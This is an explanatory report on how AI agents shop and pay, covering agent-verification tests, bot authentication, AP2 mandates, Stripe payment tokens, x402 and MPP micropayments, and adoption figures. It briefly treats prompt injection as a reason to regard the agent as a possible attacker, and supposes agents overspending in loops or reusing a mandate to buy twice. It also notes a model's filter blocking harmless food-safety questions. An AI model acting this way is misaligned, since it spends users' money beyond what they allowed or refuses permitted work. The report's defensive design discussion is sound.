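For decades websites have used CAPTCHAs, small puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. An agent-facing interface can't use them, because its intended callers are programs. Its operator may still want to keep out simple scripts, which can send millions of junk orders or reviews at almost no cost. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) suggests asking callers for evidence that a language model is taking part. Each request takes up a person's attention or an agent's tokens, so neither can send millions as easily as a script can. A signed identity doesn't provide this evidence, because a script can sign with the agent's key.

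Their test is a reading exercise. The service fills a template with random names and numbers to make a report of roughly 600 to 1,100 words, then asks a question about it. In one example, the report describes laboratory tests on six substances, and the question is which of two receptors, GABA-A or CXCR4, had the higher IC50, a measure of potency. The values, 0.14 and 8.35, are in the text, surrounded by other numbers and an early conclusion that is later withdrawn. The service chose the values, so it can check the answer without running a model. Making and checking a test takes about a third of a millisecond.

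Eight fairly small, cheap models each answered the same 100 questions and got 96.5% right overall, with scores from 85% to 100%. The typical response took between 1.4 and 6.1 seconds, depending on the model, and a test used 1,647 tokens on average. Two simple scripts got 21% and 4%. (Claude Haiku 5.5 lost two points because its safety filter blocked questions about food safety.)

These scripts were weak attacks. One looked for words near those in the question, and the other applied a few fixed patterns. Neither was written for these reports, which come from only 40 templates. Xu and Li acknowledge that an attacker who collects enough tests could reconstruct the templates, and they advise changing them regularly. Even the script with the 21% success rate would get in after about five attempts on average if the service allowed unlimited tries.

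An attacker can also pay for a model to take the test. At $2 per million tokens, a test costs about a third of a cent, so a million junk orders would cost about $3,300 if the service tested every one. If one pass covered 1,000 orders, the cost would fall to about $3.30. Xu and Li accept that using a model this way meets their requirement, and say the test's value depends on whether the added cost changes the economics of abuse. More frequent tests would raise costs for attackers and honest agents alike.

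They also tried to recognise agents by their behaviour. Twelve people, six kinds of script and three kinds of agent made 720 visits to a test shop, and they trained four statistical classifiers to tell these visitors apart using 40 features, such as scrolling, clicks and pauses. On a shopping task left out of the training, the classifiers averaged 95.8% correct, and the best made no mistakes in 600 visits. All the errors confused scripts with agents. No classifier mistook a person for a program, though the test group included only four people.

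The result is promising, but the classifiers may have learned to recognise these particular programs rather than agents in general. The tests used new tasks and new people, but the same scripts and agents as the training data, and all three agents used the same family of models. Xu and Li also note that a script could imitate an agent's pauses.

The suggested scoring rule also has a gap. A caller gets full marks if it either passes the reading test or presents a verified declaration that it is an agent. A script with a valid key could therefore get full marks without using a model, which the test was meant to prevent.

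Services also probably shouldn't put so much weight on whether a model is present. In ServiceNow's comparison of office tasks, agents were cheapest per completed task when they wrote code to call the APIs, and much of that traffic would look like a script's. A shop that blocked it would be turning away efficient agents. For most services, limiting requests per account or charging for heavy use would deal with junk more directly. The test may suit an open forum for agents better, where there are no accounts to limit and junk wastes other agents' tokens.

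### Anonymity and gatekeepers

An agent that identifies itself gives up the anonymity people have when they browse most shops, so a shop can treat it differently. The shop might hide its prices from a price-comparison agent or show better offers to a partner's agent. Nottingham reports anecdotal evidence that some sites already use IP addresses and similar clues to withhold commercially sensitive information, such as prices, from automated visitors. Signatures would let sites single out agents more accurately.

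Gatekeeping is the larger worry. If sites admit only agents on an approved list, a new agent can't be useful to anyone until whoever keeps the list approves it. Nottingham describes fears that this could push some markets towards centralisation and stop people from using accessibility tools or their own agents. A *DRAFT Charter* for the Web Bot Auth group stated that its design "should not introduce any new 'choke points'". In the approved version, the group need only take care "to avoid architectural bottlenecks".

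But signatures can also help small bot operators. Sites already block by IP address, which hurts these operators most because they can't afford addresses of their own. A signature lets them build a reputation on rented servers. Nottingham also notes that some bots are more powerful than the sites they visit, so giving sites more control doesn't always favour the more powerful side.

Meunier and Major reply that signing is voluntary, that a missing signature is no evidence against the sender, and that an agent that wants to stay anonymous should use something else. They also advise tying keys to a company or role rather than a person, so that sites can't use them to track individuals. An operator can decline to identify its agent, as Perplexity did on Amazon, but each site decides how to treat unsigned requests. If the large sites turn unsigned agents away, signing will in practice be required.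 TinyFish reports that one network provider has documented a default block on agents, starting 15 September, that covers pages with advertisements on newly added sites.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way to admit agents without identifying them. An operator registers with an "anchor", an organisation that checks that it meets published requirements, such as being a registered company or paying $100, and then issues a signed endorsement. On its first visit to a shop, the agent presents a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it holds a valid endorsement without revealing whose it is. The shop then gives the agent a credential for a limited number of requests. The proof also contains a value that stays the same for a given endorsement, shop and period, so an agent can't use one endorsement to collect several credentials from the same shop in that period.

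The shop can then limit each agent's traffic, but it can't use the credential to single out a rival's agent or connect one visit with the next. It also can't ban a badly behaved agent by name or study how that agent behaves over time. Rescorla and Barnes say they left out these controls on purpose. An operator could still get around the limits by registering several times if registration is cheap. The design has not yet had a serious security review. The working group gave each proposal 40 minutes on its July 2026 agenda.

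Anchors could become gatekeepers too. A shop can refuse every agent that a particular anchor has endorsed, and a large network company could run its own anchor and turn operators away. Competition between anchors would help if shops accept more than one or two of them.

A shop could use both methods. An agent that is only comparing keyboards has no more reason to identify itself than a person looking in the window, so an anonymous credential with a request limit should be enough. Once the agent places an order, the shop needs a delivery address and someone to contact if the payment fails. Those details already remove most of the buyer's anonymity towards the shop, so a signature and a delegated token reveal little more.

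## How does an agent pay, and how is its permission to spend proved?

An online card payment rests on the assumption that a person saw the price and pressed the button. If Ana buys a keyboard herself, her card number, and perhaps a code sent to her phone, are evidence that she agreed to the total on the page. They are much weaker evidence if her agent enters them. The agent may have misread her request, the shop may have raised the price since she asked, or someone may have tricked the agent into buying something else. Her bank sees the same kind of charge in every case. Giving the agent access to her shop account doesn't prove that she agreed to pay $75.59 either.

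Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to supply the missing evidence that a user has permitted an agent's purchase. AP2 uses mandates, which are signed, machine-checkable records of what the user has allowed the agent to buy.

### Two mandates

The current version, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two kinds of mandate. The agent gives the shop a checkout mandate, which covers the goods. The payment mandate, which covers the money, goes to the credential provider (the company that holds Ana's card details, such as a digital wallet), the shop's payment processor and sometimes the card network. The companies that move the money therefore don't have to learn what she bought.

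Either mandate can be closed or open. A closed mandate covers one particular order, while an open mandate lets the agent choose an order later within set limits.

If Ana is present, she approves the final order, and both mandates are closed from the start:

1. The shop sends the agent the complete order, with shipping, tax and the total, and signs it.
2. The agent prepares the two mandates. Both contain a hash of the shop's order, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the order. The payment mandate also names the shop, the amount and the card.
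3. A trusted screen shows Ana the details. When she approves, the software behind the screen signs both mandates. No language model may run this screen.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment credential for this purchase.
5. The agent gives the shop the credential and the checkout mandate. The shop compares the fingerprint with its own order, and its processor takes the payment.
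6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

The mandates add fairly little here. AP2's specification notes that an ordinary checkout can often replace this procedure, since Ana sees the final order either way.

They matter more if Ana is absent. In that case, she approves two open mandates, which contain her limits and the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable order, it signs the closed mandates with its private key and sends them with the open ones. The shop and the payment companies use ordinary software to check the order against her limits.

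| Document | Contents | Signed by, user present | Signed by, user absent | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | Acceptable products and shops | Not used | User | Shop |
| Closed checkout mandate | Fingerprint of one order | User | Agent | Shop |
| Open payment mandate | Limits on amount, payee and date | Not used | User | Payment companies |
| Closed payment mandate | Amount, payee, card, fingerprint of the order | User | Agent | Payment companies |

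AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows two methods of signing for the user, Ana. In one, Ana signs with a digital credential from an issuer that the shop trusts. In the other, the company that provides her agent shows her the mandate and signs it with its own key, which the agent must not be able to reach. The second method is simpler because Ana needs no credential, but the signature shows only that the company vouches for her consent, which is rather weak evidence if her complaint is against that company.

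### Up to $80, by Friday

Suppose that on Monday, 26 October, Ana tells her agent to buy a keyboard for up to $80 by Friday. Before she leaves for work, the agent has to state how it has interpreted her request, and she has to approve that interpretation.

The agent can't simply write "a keyboard" in the mandate. The product limit in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* is a list of product IDs, so the agent has to search first and propose some candidates. Here it picks the two keyboards from the invented shop. Without the signatures, the open checkout mandate looks roughly like this:

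```
{ "vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",
      "allowed": [ { "name": "Keyboard shop",
                     "website": "https://shop.example" } ] },
    { "type": "checkout.line_items",
      "items": [ { "id": "line_1", "quantity": 1,
        "acceptable_items": [
          { "id": "kb-207", "title": "Compact keyboard" },
          { "id": "kb-311", "title": "Full-size keyboard" } ] } ] } ],
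  "cnf": { ... },
  "exp": 1793404799 }
```

and the open payment mandate like this:

```
{ "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 8000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [ { "name": "Keyboard shop",
                     "website": "https://shop.example" } ] },
    { "type": "payment.execution_date",
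      "not_after": "2026-10-30T23:59:59Z" },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "FzLo..." } ],
  "cnf": { ... },
  "exp": 1793404799 }
```

The agent's public key goes in `cnf`, and `exp` is the last second of Friday. The reference at the end ties the payment to Ana's checkout mandate, so a thief can't use it for an unrelated order. These are the results of seven attempts to buy:

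| Attempted purchase | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compact keyboard on Wednesday, $75.59 | Passes | Everything is within the limits |
| The same after the shop raises its price from $64 to $68, $79.94 | Passes | The total is still under $80 |
| Full-size keyboard, $91.36 | Fails | Shipping and tax take it over $80 |
| Compact keyboard and a $3 cable, $78.85 | Fails | The cable isn't on the list |
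| Compact keyboard from another shop | Fails | The mandates name only one shop |
| Compact keyboard on Saturday | Fails | The mandates have expired |
| A second compact keyboard on Thursday | Should fail, but might pass | See below |

The $80 limit doesn't stop the agent from buying a second keyboard, because it applies to each payment and each keyboard costs $75.59. AP2 forbids the agent to reuse an open mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. But AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* only allows payment companies to reject overlapping mandates and doesn't require them to. If the agent's software breaks the rule and nobody else checks, Ana pays $151.18 for two keyboards.

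A purchase can meet the mandates and still not be what Ana wanted. The agent may have put the German version of the compact keyboard on the list by mistake, under a title that doesn't mention the layout. Or it may order on Friday evening when she needed the keyboard delivered by Friday. The mandates allow this because the date limit covers only the payment, and none of AP2's standard limits covers delivery. The mandate can also block a purchase Ana would have been happy to make. If she meant $80 before shipping and tax, it blocks the full-size keyboard.

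The product list also makes the agent less useful. If a better keyboard goes on sale on Wednesday, the agent can't buy it without asking her again. The agent could leave the list out, but then the mandate would cover anything the shop sells for under $80. Developers can define new kinds of limit, such as on layout or delivery date, but a shop must reject any mandate containing a limit its software doesn't recognise, so a new limit is of little use until many shops support it.

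The AP2 specification is still inconsistent in places. Its *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but the example gives 100.50. A developer who copied the example might write Ana's $80 limit as 80.00. A strict shop or wallet would reject that, and one that ignored the decimals would set her limit at 80 cents. Software that read a correctly written 8000 as dollars would set it at $8,000. Version 0.2 came out in April 2026, and AP2's developers have handed the standard to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body, so there is time to fix such problems.

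### A token for one shop

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) comes from OpenAI and Stripe, a payment company. According to Splunk's *The Agent Economy*, ACP gives shops and agents a shared language for retail and has been live since September 2025 with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout. Its payment method is simpler than AP2's. The assistant limits what the shop can charge, and the payment company enforces the limit.

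With Stripe, an assistant pays using a Shared Payment Token. The assistant already has the user's card or another payment method on file, and when the user wants to buy something, it creates a token that stands in for that payment method. In Stripe's conference session *Machine payments and the protocols behind agentic commerce*, the engineer Steve Kaliski says the token specifies one seller, a maximum amount, a currency and an expiry time, and includes some data for fraud checks. He demonstrated this with a token for up to $25, valid for a month. A charge of $25 went through, and Stripe declined one of $50.

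The shop never receives the full card number. It charges the token through its own Stripe account, with its usual fraud checks, and it remains the seller of record, meaning the business that the customer has bought from and can ask for a refund. Its prices and orders also stay in its own systems. (The token isn't tied to ACP. Kaliski used it with a UCP checkout.)

If Ana's assistant gave the keyboard shop a token for up to $80, valid until Friday, Stripe would decline the $91.36 charge for the full-size keyboard, which the payment mandate also ruled out. But Stripe would allow a charge for the compact keyboard with the $3 cable, or an $80 charge for something else, because the token doesn't list products.

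The difference matters most when Ana disputes the charge. This is what each method would show:

| Ana's complaint | AP2 mandates | Payment token |
|---|---|---|
| The shop charged more than she allowed | The total or limit she approved | The maximum, which Stripe should have enforced |
| She never allowed the purchase | A signature from her, or from her agent's provider | An assistant created the token from her saved card |
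| The shop sent the wrong product | The order that the shop signed, but not what was in the box | Nothing about products |
| The agent chose badly | The choice was within her limits | The price was within her limits |

Besides the token, the shop and the assistant both keep order histories, which a bank can ask for. Each company can edit its own history, but altering a signed mandate invalidates its signature.

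AP2 therefore provides better evidence in principle, but the value of that evidence depends on whether banks and card networks accept it. The specification does not specify how they should use it, how long anyone must keep it or how to retrieve it. With the token, one company sees both the limit and the charge and can stop an excessive payment before there is a dispute, but everyone has to deal with that company. A shop could use both methods, since AP2 works with any payment instrument. Neither determines who bears the loss, which is a legal question.

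### Why a one-cent payment needs another method

Besides buying things for people, agents buy what they need for their own work, such as a weather record, a database search or a few seconds of computing time. Visa calls these purchases "micro commerce", and they usually cost well under a dollar.

A common card rate for small online sellers in the United States is 2.9% plus 30 cents. On a price of *p* dollars, the fee is

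fee = 0.029 × p + 0.30

The fee on a one-cent request is $0.30029, about thirty times the price. The seller loses money on any sale under about 31 cents, and the fee is less than a tenth of the price only on sales over about $4.23. On Ana's $75.59 order, the fee is $2.49, or 3.3%.

The usual solution is to pay in advance. If an agent's developer buys 1,000 one-cent requests for $10, the card fee is 59 cents, which most sellers can accept. This works well for a service the agent uses often, but badly when the agent needs one answer each from fifty services, because somebody has to open fifty accounts and leave money in each.

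The designers of the web foresaw a need for small payments. When a web server can't find a page, it sends the code 404. They also set aside code 402, "Payment Required", but for decades it had no standard use. x402, which Coinbase launched with Cloudflare in May 2025, uses it as follows:

1. The agent asks a server for yesterday's weather in New York.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a price of one cent.
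3. The agent's wallet software signs an authorisation for one cent and repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
4. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the signature, records the payment on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and pays the network's fee.
5. The server sends the weather.

The agent nearly always pays in USDC, a stablecoin (a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar). It needs no account with the weather service, and neither side needs to have heard of the other.

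Stripe and Tempo launched the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) on 18 March 2026. Tempo is a blockchain start-up that Stripe and the investment firm Paradigm incubated, according to Weiss (2026), in *Stripe-backed crypto startup Tempo releases AI payments protocol, launches blockchain*. MPP follows nearly the same sequence but puts the payment in the parts of a web request that usually carry login details. With most of the content shortened, the exchange looks like this:

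```
GET /weather?zip=10001

402 Payment Required
WWW-Authenticate: Payment id="abc123", realm="weather.example",
                  method="tempo", intent="charge", request="eyJ..."

GET /weather?zip=10001
Authorization: Payment ...

200 OK
Payment-Receipt: ...
```

In Kaliski's demonstration of such an exchange, the first reply contained the price, one cent in USDC, and the address to pay. The second request included the payment, which the server verified before returning the data.

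The main difference is that MPP isn't tied to blockchains. MPP's *Frequently asked questions* lists stablecoins on Tempo, cards and Lightning (a network for small Bitcoin payments) as methods already in use. Cards have a fixed fee, so they make sense only for larger amounts. For frequent requests to one service, MPP also has a "session", in which small payments add up before they settle. MPP's website explains how one server can offer both protocols and accept either kind of payment.

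Blockchain payments aren't free either. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) reports a median payment of 0.6 cents in August on Base, a blockchain built by Coinbase. Network fees took about a fifth of a typical payment, or roughly 0.12 cents. That is far less than 30 cents, but as a percentage of the payment it is about six times the card fee on Ana's order. Facilitators currently pay the network fees themselves and mostly charge nothing, but it isn't clear that they can do so indefinitely.

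### How much money moves this way

Bitquery's headline figure of $2.59 billion in August is far too high as a measure of x402. It covers every payment made with the kind of signed USDC authorisation that x402 uses, including those made through other services. One contract that moves money between blockchains accounted for 88% of the total.

The best estimate comes from Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for TRM Labs, which sells tools for tracing blockchain payments. He counted only payments through known x402 facilitators, which came to $52.7 million in 198.9 million transactions between May 2025 and September 2026, or about 26 cents each. He then removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk transfers from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. The remaining $25.6 million, about half of the total, looked like real trade.

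The agents' share is harder to estimate, because a script that runs every hour leaves the same record as an agent. Hodge used two tests. The looser test counted any payer whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in amount. By that test, agents accounted for 7.5% of the remaining trade, or about $1.9 million. The stricter test also required activity over several months, plus either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. By that test, the share was 0.6%, or about $150,000. The true figure could lie outside this range, because an agent that pays one service the same price every time fails both tests, and a script that makes small payments of varying amounts passes at least the looser one.

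By contrast, Bitquery's definition classifies 71% of August's payments as coming from agents, mainly because the payments are so small. But Bitquery also reports that two repeating loops make up 83% of the agent payments it found. In one, a few hundred addresses on the Polygon blockchain sent exactly one cent at a time to a few dozen others, for a total of about $57,000. Bitquery also gives $57,000 as the total that agents moved on Base and Polygon together, which can't be right, because the other loop, on Base, made 13.2 million payments of about 0.7 cents in 52 days, or roughly $92,000.

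Other estimates of the real trade are similar to Hodge's. Visa and the data firm Artemis counted $15.0 million up to 21 April 2026, after removing test payments and wash trades (sham sales between wallets that work together). They also counted $25,000 for MPP in its first few weeks. Forkast cites a CoinDesk estimate from March of about $28,000 a day, or around $850,000 a month.

It isn't clear whether the trade is growing. According to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*, monthly volume fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026. But Sandmark's *Polygon Just Overtook Base in the Race for Real AI-Agent Payments* (2026) claimed in August that genuine volume had passed its earlier peak. A reasonable guess is that real trade through x402 comes to about a million dollars a month, with agents responsible for a small part of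 it.

The median seller on Base took only $2.50 in August, and fewer than 6% of July's sellers received any payment that month. Only 95 sellers had at least 1,000 payments in July, but 96.8% of them were still trading in August.

Forrester's *Why Stripe's Machine Payments Protocol Signals A Turning Point For Micropayments* argues that earlier attempts at small payments failed only because people hesitate before every purchase, however small. Visa blames the fixed card fee. x402 removes both obstacles, yet the amounts paid through it are still small after more than a year. It may just be early, or few services may be worth a separate payment from an agent that has never used them before.

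### Refunds, runaway spending and dirty money

A card payment can be reversed if the bank accepts the customer's complaint, but a payment on a blockchain is generally final. If the agent pays the weather service its cent on a blockchain and receives nothing, it has no bank to complain to. Visa, which earns its money from cards, rightly points out that there is also no settled way to reverse a mistaken payment once agents are paying each other thousands of times an hour.

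A one-cent refund isn't worth the trouble, because the agent has lost only the price of one request and can stop using the service. For larger amounts, a third party can hold the money in escrow until the sale is complete. Bitquery found an escrow service on Base that handled 168,506 payments in August and refunded 70 of them. Bitquery takes the low refund rate as a sign that buyers are satisfied, though it could also mean that few of them check what they receive. Most of this escrow business doesn't involve one-cent requests, since the largest processor's payments averaged about $32.

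Runaway spending is a bigger danger, because a small price per request doesn't limit the number of requests. The busy wallet on Base made about three payments a second, day and night, and spent around $1,800 a day. Its owner may want that, but an agent stuck in a loop could do the same. The hesitation that Forrester sees as an obstacle also stops a person from buying the same thing 13 million times.

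Asking Ana to approve each payment makes little sense for such small amounts, since a minute of her attention is worth more than a cent. An overall budget works better. AP2 supports this for repeated payments by adding up what the agent has spent under a mandate and refusing any payment that would exceed the budget. A simpler method, which also works with x402, is to give the agent its own wallet with $5 in it, so that Ana can lose no more than that.

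The third objection is about money laundering. Banks look for unusually large payments and unusual numbers of payments. Hodge warns that agents' payments are too small for nearly all checks on size to catch, and too numerous for nearly all checks on number to be useful. If a bank's software flags every wallet with thousands of payments, it will flag every busy agent. Nobody reviews the payments before they go out, and the public registers of agents are voluntary and don't verify who owns a wallet.

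Very small payments are an awkward way to launder money, though. Moving $10,000 one cent at a time takes a million payments, and at Bitquery's estimated rate, someone would have to pay about $1,200 in network fees. The ledger is also public, which is how Hodge found wallets paying themselves. He recommends better registration and monitoring based on the number of payments. His employer would be well placed to sell these services. His analysis shows that the usual checks might miss criminals using x402 in this way, but not that any are doing so.

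### What Ana signed and what she meant

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads takes control of what it does. They therefore treat the agent itself as a possible attacker. The limits in a mandate can't make the agent choose well, but they cap the loss if an attack or an honest misunderstanding leads it to choose badly.

Suppose Ana asks for a keyboard for her shared office, and the agent doesn't realise that it has to be quiet. It lists two noisy ones, she approves the list between meetings, and the agent buys one. The signatures are all valid, and they prove that Ana, or a company vouching for her, approved those two products at that shop for up to $80. They can't prove that the agent understood why she wanted a keyboard, because the signed terms didn't cover that.

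The first version of AP2 came a little closer, because its "intent mandate" could include the agent's understanding of the request in ordinary language. Ana might have seen "a keyboard for an office" and noticed that "quiet" was missing. The mandate would also have left a record of the misunderstanding for a later dispute. The current mandates have no field for this, although the agent must still repeat the request back to Ana before she approves a purchase to be made in her absence. A shop's software can check product IDs exactly, which it can't do with "quiet". But Ana doesn't know what kb-207 sounds like, so she has to rely on the description on the screen when she approves it.

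## Are shops and shoppers using these interfaces, and who controls them?

Many shops now have an interface for agents, but few have sold much through one. Most of them got it automatically from Shopify, which hosts their stores. Shoppers often use AI assistants to look for products but have been reluctant to pay within them, and ChatGPT's own checkout lasted only about six months.

### Six months of Instant Checkout

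OpenAI opened Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), people in the United States could buy from American Etsy sellers without leaving the conversation, and more than a million Shopify merchants would follow. To buy a product in the results, a user pressed "Buy" and confirmed the address and card. ChatGPT passed the order to the seller through ACP, and the seller took the payment, shipped the product and paid OpenAI a small fee. Each purchase could contain only one item.

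Walmart announced in October that it would join. *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reports that the company offered about 200,000 products this way from November. In the announcement, Walmart's chief executive, Doug McMillon, said that shopping by search bar and long lists of results was "about to change" (Walmart, 2025).

Sales were disappointing. In March 2026 Daniel Danker, who leads Walmart's work on AI and product design, told WIRED that shoppers were a third as likely to buy products sold in the chat as products they had to click through to Walmart's website to buy.

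Danker blamed the checkout's limit of one item at a time. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) quotes him saying customers feared they would "receive five boxes when they actually just want it all in one". Many already had other things in their Walmart basket and didn't want to pay for one item separately. PPC Land's *Walmart's ChatGPT checkout flopped* (2026) gives the example of a television, which is frustrating to install if nobody reminded the buyer to add a cable. Vitamins and protein supplements sold best, particularly to people who had asked ChatGPT about weight-loss drugs.

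An Etsy spokesperson told Modern Retail that Instant Checkout had not brought in a large volume of sales. The spokesperson said this was unsurprising for such a new channel and that ChatGPT's recommendations did send shoppers to Etsy's site. Etsy was planning its own app inside ChatGPT and expected the app to give it more control over what shoppers see than OpenAI's template did.

OpenAI gave its reasons on 24 March in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026). It wrote that the first version had not been flexible enough, so merchants would use their own checkouts while OpenAI concentrated on helping people find products. This explanation is vaguer than what the retailers said but consistent with it. Earlier that month, The Information had reported that OpenAI's staff saw people research products in ChatGPT but not buy them there. Similarly, in a survey in Forrester's *What It Means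 That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back* (2026), adults in the United States, Britain and Canada who regularly use AI assistants for answers said that completing a purchase was what they used them for least.

The checkout didn't disappear at once. TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery* reported that OpenAI's documentation still offered it to approved partners. Shopify's messages were also confusing. It told merchants in an email that buyers would soon "complete purchases inside ChatGPT", according to Modern Retail's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts* (2026). Two weeks later, a Shopify executive explained that buyers would complete purchases on the merchant's own website, opened in ChatGPT's built-in browser.

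On 10 November 2026, OpenAI launched Businesses in ChatGPT, a set of tools that let a company claim its profile, upload prices and stock levels, and see how often ChatGPT mentions it, according to CNA's *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles*. If the company is an eligible online business in the United States, it can also set up a Business Agent to answer shoppers' questions about the company's products.

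### What Instant Checkout tested

Instant Checkout tested whether people want to pay inside a chat window. ChatGPT sent the order to the shop through the API only after a person had picked the product, pressed the button and confirmed the details. In their explanations, Walmart and Etsy cite the basket, the template and shoppers' habits, not errors in sending orders, so the episode gives no reason to doubt that software can buy through an API. In the Mannheim test shops, agents filled baskets and paid more reliably through APIs than on web pages.

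Walmart's comparison was a rough test even of the chat window, because it involved different products and because a shopper who clicks through to a website may be readier to buy than one who is still asking questions. The service also never got the live stock levels, coupons, loyalty points and store pick-up that one retail executive had told Modern Retail in October it would need. A version with these features might have sold more. But Meta had phased out the checkouts inside Facebook and Instagram by August 2025, so buying inside another company's app had already disappointed once without AI.

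A better test of the API would be an agent that buys things while its user does something else. BetaKit's *Shopify posts $462-million USD net income* reports that Shopify first saw shoppers experimenting with this between July and September 2026. Interest in such agents has grown since Meta released its own, Muse, in September. Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, said on a podcast in October that fairly large purchases through agents were becoming more frequent, but he gave no number.

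### Twenty-six shops or four thousand?

PPC Land's *Only 26 sites have implemented UCP* (21 May 2026) reported that UCP had hardly spread four months after its launch. The count came from Originality.ai, which sells software for detecting AI-written text. Between February and May, the company used the search service PublicWWW to look for the path of a UCP manifest, `/.well-known/ucp`, across more than 3 million websites and found it on 26.

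That figure is far too low. UCP Checker's *The State of Agentic Commerce* (2026) had already found 4,014 shops with a valid manifest on 17 April. UCP Checker makes tools for the standard, so it benefits from reporting a large number, but its crawler checks each shop's manifest. PublicWWW searches the code of web pages, and a shop can serve a manifest without mentioning it on any page. This probably explains most of the difference.

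The larger figure isn't a good estimate of the total either, because it covers only the shops the crawler had found. It grew by a third in a month, but some of the "new" shops may have had UCP for weeks before the crawler found them. All but 32 of the 4,014 were on Shopify. According to Lumar, a company that audits websites, Shopify decided in June to turn UCP on by default for every store (*UCP profile*, 2026). Shopify (2026) says that millions of businesses use its software, so millions of shops probably now have a manifest, nearly all of them because of Shopify's decision.

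There is much less evidence of use outside Shopify. *Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) for WooCommerce*, siteupgradepro.com's add-on for a popular kind of shop software, has only 20 active installations. Lumar found no manifest at Walmart, Target, Etsy or Wayfair, which all helped develop UCP. Walmart and Target do sell through Google's Gemini using the standard, presumably over a private connection. Other companies' agents have no way to find that connection, so they can't use it to buy from these shops, even though UCP is an open standard.

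A manifest also doesn't guarantee that an agent can shop. UCP Checker graded 1,183 shops by having agents try them. Nine of them (0.8%) worked flawlessly, and at 289 the agents couldn't complete any step. UCP Checker reports the flawless share as 0.2% because it divides by all 4,014 shops, including those it hadn't graded. Common faults included adding the wrong size or colour to the basket and offering products that had sold out. None of the 4,014 shops declared support for AP2's mandates, so under UCP's rules the user had to place each order.

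MCP servers are harder to count because they have no agreed address where a crawler could look. But MCP has broad support from the companies that make agents. Machine-First Architecture lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business as adopters. Shopify offers UCP mainly over MCP, so most of the shops in UCP Checker's count also have an MCP interface.

### Fast growth from a small base

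The best-known figures on orders come from Shopify's own records. On 3 November its president, Harley Finkelstein, told investors that visits to its merchants' shops from AI assistants were 2.6 times as high as a year earlier, and orders were 3.3 times as high. Observer's *Shopify CEO Tobi Lütke’s $3.7 Billion Quarter Tests His A.I. Shopping Strategy* (2026) reports that these visitors were also 64% more likely to buy, apparently compared with visitors from ordinary search. PYMNTS's *Shopify’s AI Traffic Triples as Shoppers Skip the Search Bar* reports that visits and orders had both tripled in the previous quarter.

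Finkelstein also said that shopping through agents was still small in volume. If assistants had brought in one order in a thousand a year ago, growth of this kind would have raised their share to about three in a thousand, or slightly less, because other orders grew too. Most of these orders probably came from people who followed a link to a product an assistant had recommended and paid on the shop's website.

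Other figures also suggest that use is low. Gillham (2026), in *UCP (Universal Commerce Protocol), Agentic Commerce Adoption*, cites a study in which less than 0.2% of visits to online shops came from AI assistants, about a two-hundredth as many as came from Google's unpaid search results. Instacart told Modern Retail that a very small percentage of its orders began with AI agents.

Gillham also repeats a much larger figure of about $67 billion for sales driven by AI and agents in the week around Black Friday 2025. But his page attributes AI's influence on orders that week to personalised recommendations and customer-service conversations. That seems to include a shop's own list of "products you may like", so the $67 billion doesn't measure what agents bought.

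Shopify's newer claim that visitors from assistants are more likely to buy may not hold everywhere. Gillham cites data in which such visitors were 49% less likely to buy than others in January 2025 and 23% less likely in July. The two sets of figures cover different shops and use different comparisons. Still, it makes sense that visitors from assistants would be more likely to buy, since someone who has already compared keyboards in a chat has less left to decide at the shop.

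### Whose customer is she?

A shop that does nothing but fill orders placed through an AI assistant can lose much of what makes its customers valuable. Marshal Cohen, a retail adviser at the research firm Circana, asked in Modern Retail, "Why would I want to give someone else control of my customer base?" A shop wants to suggest other products, run a loyalty scheme and learn what people looked at before they bought. If it can't do any of this, it competes mainly on price and delivery.

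Walmart has therefore moved its own assistant, Sparky, into ChatGPT, and announced plans to do the same in Gemini. A shopper in ChatGPT signs in to her Walmart account and talks to Sparky. Her basket is the same one as on Walmart's website and app, and she pays Walmart directly. Albu reports that Walmart was also talking with Anthropic about a version for Claude.

This solves the problem of the five boxes and protects Walmart's advertising. Walmart's global advertising revenue was $6.4 billion in its 2026 financial year, according to PPC Land. Walmart began testing advertisements in Sparky in November 2025. Sparky's users spend about 35% more per order than other shoppers, though some of the difference may be because people with a big shopping list are more likely to ask for help. Danker admits that Sparky is slow and that its answers are often weak.

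According to Danker, ChatGPT brings Walmart new customers at about twice the rate of search engines, so Walmart can't simply stay out of it. ChatGPT still chooses which shops to show when a user asks for a toaster without naming a shop.

OpenAI wants to keep that choice. When it launched Instant Checkout, it said results were unsponsored and products with the feature got no preference. But the same post listed "whether Instant Checkout is enabled" among the factors it used to rank several shops selling the same product. A shop that had agreed to pay the fee could therefore rank above one that hadn't.

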